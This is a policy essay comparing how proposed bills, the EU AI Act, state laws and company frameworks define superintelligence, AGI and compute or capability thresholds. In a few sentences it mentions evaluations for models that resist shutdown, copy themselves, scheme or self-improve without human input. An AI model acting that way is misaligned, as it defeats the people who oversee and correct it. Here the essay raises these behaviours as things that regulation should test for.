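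A narrower definition could have unintended effects. For example, a law might require agencies to list every AI system they use. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in that law with the narrower term "Super Intelligence", an agency could leave out an old program that flags suspicious benefit claims, even though the program could still wrongly accuse claimants of fraud.

The draft was due on 28 November. The White House does not seem to have published one by early December, but the order does not require publication, so outsiders can't tell whether the adviser delivered it.

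On the day the draft was due, Trump complained in a post that a Fox News host kept saying "Artificial". He wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence". Shamik quotes the post in *'Accuracy in language'*. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, so it has no obvious power over a television host.

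The SEC could pressure companies in several ways. The Straits Times reports that the agency could issue guidance or have its staff ask companies why their filings use another term. One of the SEC's statutes also lets it define terms and treat a similar, confusing term as misleading. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and an analysis of its costs and benefits. Companies could then challenge the rule under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

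So far the SEC has used the name "Super Intelligence" without requiring anyone else to. Maalaimalar notes that Trump's September order does not bind independent regulators and that the SEC had published no proposed rule when he posted. On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement about how companies should use "Super Intelligence" in their financial reports, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its subtitle, "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", suggests that old principles apply to new software. Ho had reported in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that Hohl's office might issue reminders about the appropriate use of AI. The statement may well be those reminders under the new name, which would be far less than Trump promised.

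Requiring companies to use the term "Super Intelligence" could leave investors worse informed. A grocery chain that forecasts its milk sales with software and a laboratory that hopes to build AI that outperforms humans at everything would both have to report using it, and an investor might reasonably think the grocer was exaggerating. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had recommended a better remedy, which was for each company to define what it means by "Artificial Intelligence" in its disclosures, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. The recommendation is not binding, but investors would learn from such definitions what the grocer's software does, regardless of the term used.

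### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman suggested that it was AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Later that month, he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them.

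The sponsors have described what they want to ban in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, describes AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release at the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Only the first description includes AI that matches human performance without exceeding it. A court would apply the bill's own text, not a summary of it.

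Astra would probably be illegal under the early summary. It can solve mathematics problems that hardly any adult could attempt, and it would very likely beat a typical adult at programming, translation or recalling facts. Because the summary refers to "tasks" as well as "domains", a prosecutor could divide these fields into hundreds of tasks and call them a broad range. The same argument might cover GPT-4, which beat most people on the bar exam in 2023. OpenAI could answer, without contradicting the summary, that "human" performance means the performance of a skilled professional, or that a range isn't broad if it leaves out much of ordinary office work.

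Whether Astra would be legal under the press release is much less clear. Suppose there are 20 domains of mental ability, and a system is better than a typical adult in eight, equal in six and worse in six. The early summary would ban this system because it matches or exceeds people in 14 domains, but the press release would allow it because it exceeds them in only eight. If its makers improved it slightly in three of the domains where it was equal, it would exceed people in 11 and become illegal under the release. Compared with leading experts, though, the improved system might be ahead in only two domains and remain legal. Nobody has published such a count for Astra, and the release doesn't specify which domains to count or which people to compare it with.

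Both descriptions are much weaker than Bostrom's definition, which requires an intellect to *greatly* exceed people in *virtually all* domains. They are closer to what others call AGI, as the table shows.

| Definition of AGI | Early summary of the bill | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2025: human level in many fields | Banned | Not necessarily banned |
| Google DeepMind's Competent AGI: 50th percentile of skilled adults at most mental tasks | Banned | Probably banned if "human" means a typical adult |
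| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Banned | Banned only if it also exceeds people in most domains |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Banned | Probably banned if enough of the work is mental |

Under the bill, OpenAI could therefore commit the crime of building superintelligence by building what its charter calls AGI. Makanju's 2024 assurance that the company's mission was only AGI would not protect it, because the bill's definition would apply rather than OpenAI's.

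The early summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the banned level. This would stop a company from avoiding the ban by selling a capable model with some of its abilities switched off. But it is hard to decide how easy the modification has to be. Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the testers changed only the software around it. The ban should presumably take the improved version into account if a customer could make a similar change in an afternoon, but probably not if the change would take a team of engineers a year.

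Vague wording is a particular problem in a criminal law, because American courts can strike down such a law if it doesn't tell people clearly enough what it forbids. A ban on *developing* superintelligence also requires a company to know how capable a model will be before training it, when there is nothing yet to test. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence might solve part of this by listing domains and tests, with advice from the board of experts the bill would create. Its choices would then matter more than the wording of either summary.

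### Disempowerment, and the pause

The bill also bans AI with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, regardless of how its other abilities compare with people's. The early summary describes these systems as able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The release refers to an ability to "destroy or disempower humanity" and mentions overthrowing the government but not undermining it.

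This part of the definition fills a gap. A system that was brilliant at hacking and designing weapons but hopeless at law, history and poetry would exceed people in only a few domains, yet it could still threaten everyone. So could a system that excelled only at designing better machines, if Good was right about an intelligence explosion.

Removing "undermining" was probably wise, because overthrowing a government is a much clearer event. Under a strict reading, the early summary covers a system that undermines the government only if doing so helps to disempower humanity. But a careless or hostile official might read it as covering any system that can undermine the government, which could include a program that writes effective political leaflets.

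Nobody can safely test the disempowerment standard directly. Evaluators would have to test parts of the ability, such as whether a model can break into computers, copy itself or resist being shut down, and experts would disagree about whether the results show that the model meets the standard. Whether a model meets it also depends on the world's defences. A model that could disable every power grid in 2026 might be harmless in 2030 if the grids had become more secure, and it would then no longer be a superintelligence in law, even though the model itself had not changed.

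Casar also wants the bill to stop particular abilities, including the design of nuclear and biological weapons and "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams explains as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". An employee who approves each new version with one click arguably supplies human input, so a company could claim to comply on that basis unless the rules specified what people have to contribute.

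The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the new department has rules and a review process in place. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers), according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. A company's engineers can work out before training starts when a system will cross that line. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would cross it after about 29 days.

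The threshold is not very high. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would apply to new models trained with as much computation as OpenAI had already used by 2023. The sponsors may intend this as a precaution. But the pause would also block a weak model trained inefficiently while allowing a better one trained with slightly less computation.

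Neither bill had left committee when Landes wrote about them after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari was then calling for the same three measures: a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed expire with it, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one. When they do, they could specify whom the system has to exceed, and in what.

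### The Statement on Superintelligence and other American measures

A ban had been proposed before the bill. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

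The statement described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is about as strict as Bostrom's definition and far stricter than either description of the Sanders–Casar bill. Astra would not qualify, because its results on office tasks are mixed. Someone who is happy with AI that is somewhat better than most people at most things could sign the statement and still oppose the bill.

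One argument for the bill's lower threshold is that it leaves a margin for error. If companies may build anything short of a system that significantly outperforms all humans, they might cross that line by accident in a single training run. But if that is the reason for the threshold, the sponsors should say so, because many people who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that the bill would also forbid weaker systems. The encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban* describes the usual target of such proposals as AI that surpasses people "in nearly all domains", which is a much higher threshold than "most".

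An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), defines superintelligence, but not all of its provisions depend on the definition. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises legislation, the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The autonomy requirement would matter for a system like Astra, which might beat people at most tasks when asked but still need them to check its work. The Sanders–Casar summaries do not mention autonomy.

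For testing, Hawley and Blumenthal instead define an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the reported threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Reaching that threshold would take about 290 days on the 10,000 chips above. Evaluators could therefore start work on a system without first agreeing on whether it is superintelligent. They would look for problems such as loss of control or "scheming behavior". The Energy Department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A separate bill, summarised by the Office of Sen. Blackburn, would set up a similar programme in the same department, so the approach has support from more than one Republican.

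The defence authorisation act for 2026, which is now law, uses the term AGI more loosely. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must consider AGI among other subjects. A loose definition does little harm here, because studying a system that isn't quite AGI would waste some of the committee's time but wouldn't send anyone to prison.

### Laws that count computation

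The most important AI laws in force use neither term. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The name sounds like AGI, but the definition does not compare models with people. Companies have extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

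California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing threshold.

These thresholds give companies much more certainty than a comparison with human intelligence would. A company can estimate the computation before it buys the chips, and the EU requires it to notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The company could lie about the number, but two honest engineers with the same records should get roughly the same answer.

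A fixed number becomes outdated as methods improve, though. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to produce the same abilities. Matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029. The 2029 model would be below both thresholds but just as dangerous as the 2026 one.

The amount of computation used in training is also a poor measure of what a model can do in use. Astra's score on ARC Prize's standard setup more than tripled between its "low" reasoning setting and its highest, with the same training. A law based only on training computation would treat the two settings as equally capable, and would not account for any gains if customers found better software to run the model with.

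The laws try to deal with some of these problems. California counts the computation used for later modifications as well as the original training, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping just below it and continuing under another name. The EU treats its threshold as a presumption. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can apply the rules to a model below it or change the threshold. This makes the EU's rule harder to evade but less predictable, because a company with a small, very capable model can't be sure it is exempt just because the model falls below the threshold.

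### Rules that name a dangerous ability

A company can also decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and add safeguards when a model acquires one, as several AI companies do in published safety frameworks. California's law requires the largest developers it covers to have such a framework and to describe how they set these capability thresholds, but leaves the choice to them.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical dangers if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. This definition specifies the people, the task and the date of the comparison, so it is far more specific than the charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI could presumably define AGI with similar care.

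Some vagueness remains, because people could disagree about whether a model's help is "meaningful" if it doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 2%. Letting novices try to make a real virus would be too dangerous, so evaluators have to rely on safer substitutes, such as written plans or harmless laboratory work. A model might also do worse in these tests than it would for a determined criminal. Each company writes and applies its own framework, so it can change a threshold that has become inconvenient, as OpenAI did with several of its descriptions of AGI.

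Capability thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone thought to name. Three hypothetical models illustrate the differences between thresholds. Sprawl is a mediocre chatbot trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Biologist was trained with only 10²⁴ operations and can do little except help a novice make a dangerous virus. Clerk was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and is better than a typical adult in most mental domains, but has no dangerous abilities.

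| Rule | Sprawl | Biologist | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban, press release | Not covered | Covered only if it could destroy or disempower humanity | Covered if "human" means a typical adult |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU presumption and the proposed US pause) | Covered | Below the line | Covered |
| 10²⁶ operations (California, New York, Hawley–Blumenthal) | Covered | Below the line | Below the line |
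| Threshold for biological weapons | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

A government that used both a computing threshold and a capability threshold would cover Sprawl and Biologist. Testing Sprawl, a harmless chatbot, would waste some effort, but missing Biologist would be much worse. Clerk is harder to deal with because it could put a great many office workers out of a job without helping anyone make a weapon, and neither California's law nor a safety framework would address that. The definitions of AGI based on paid work at least address this problem, but a government that wants to protect workers would do better to watch wages and employment, which it already measures, than to wait for someone to declare that Clerk is AGI.
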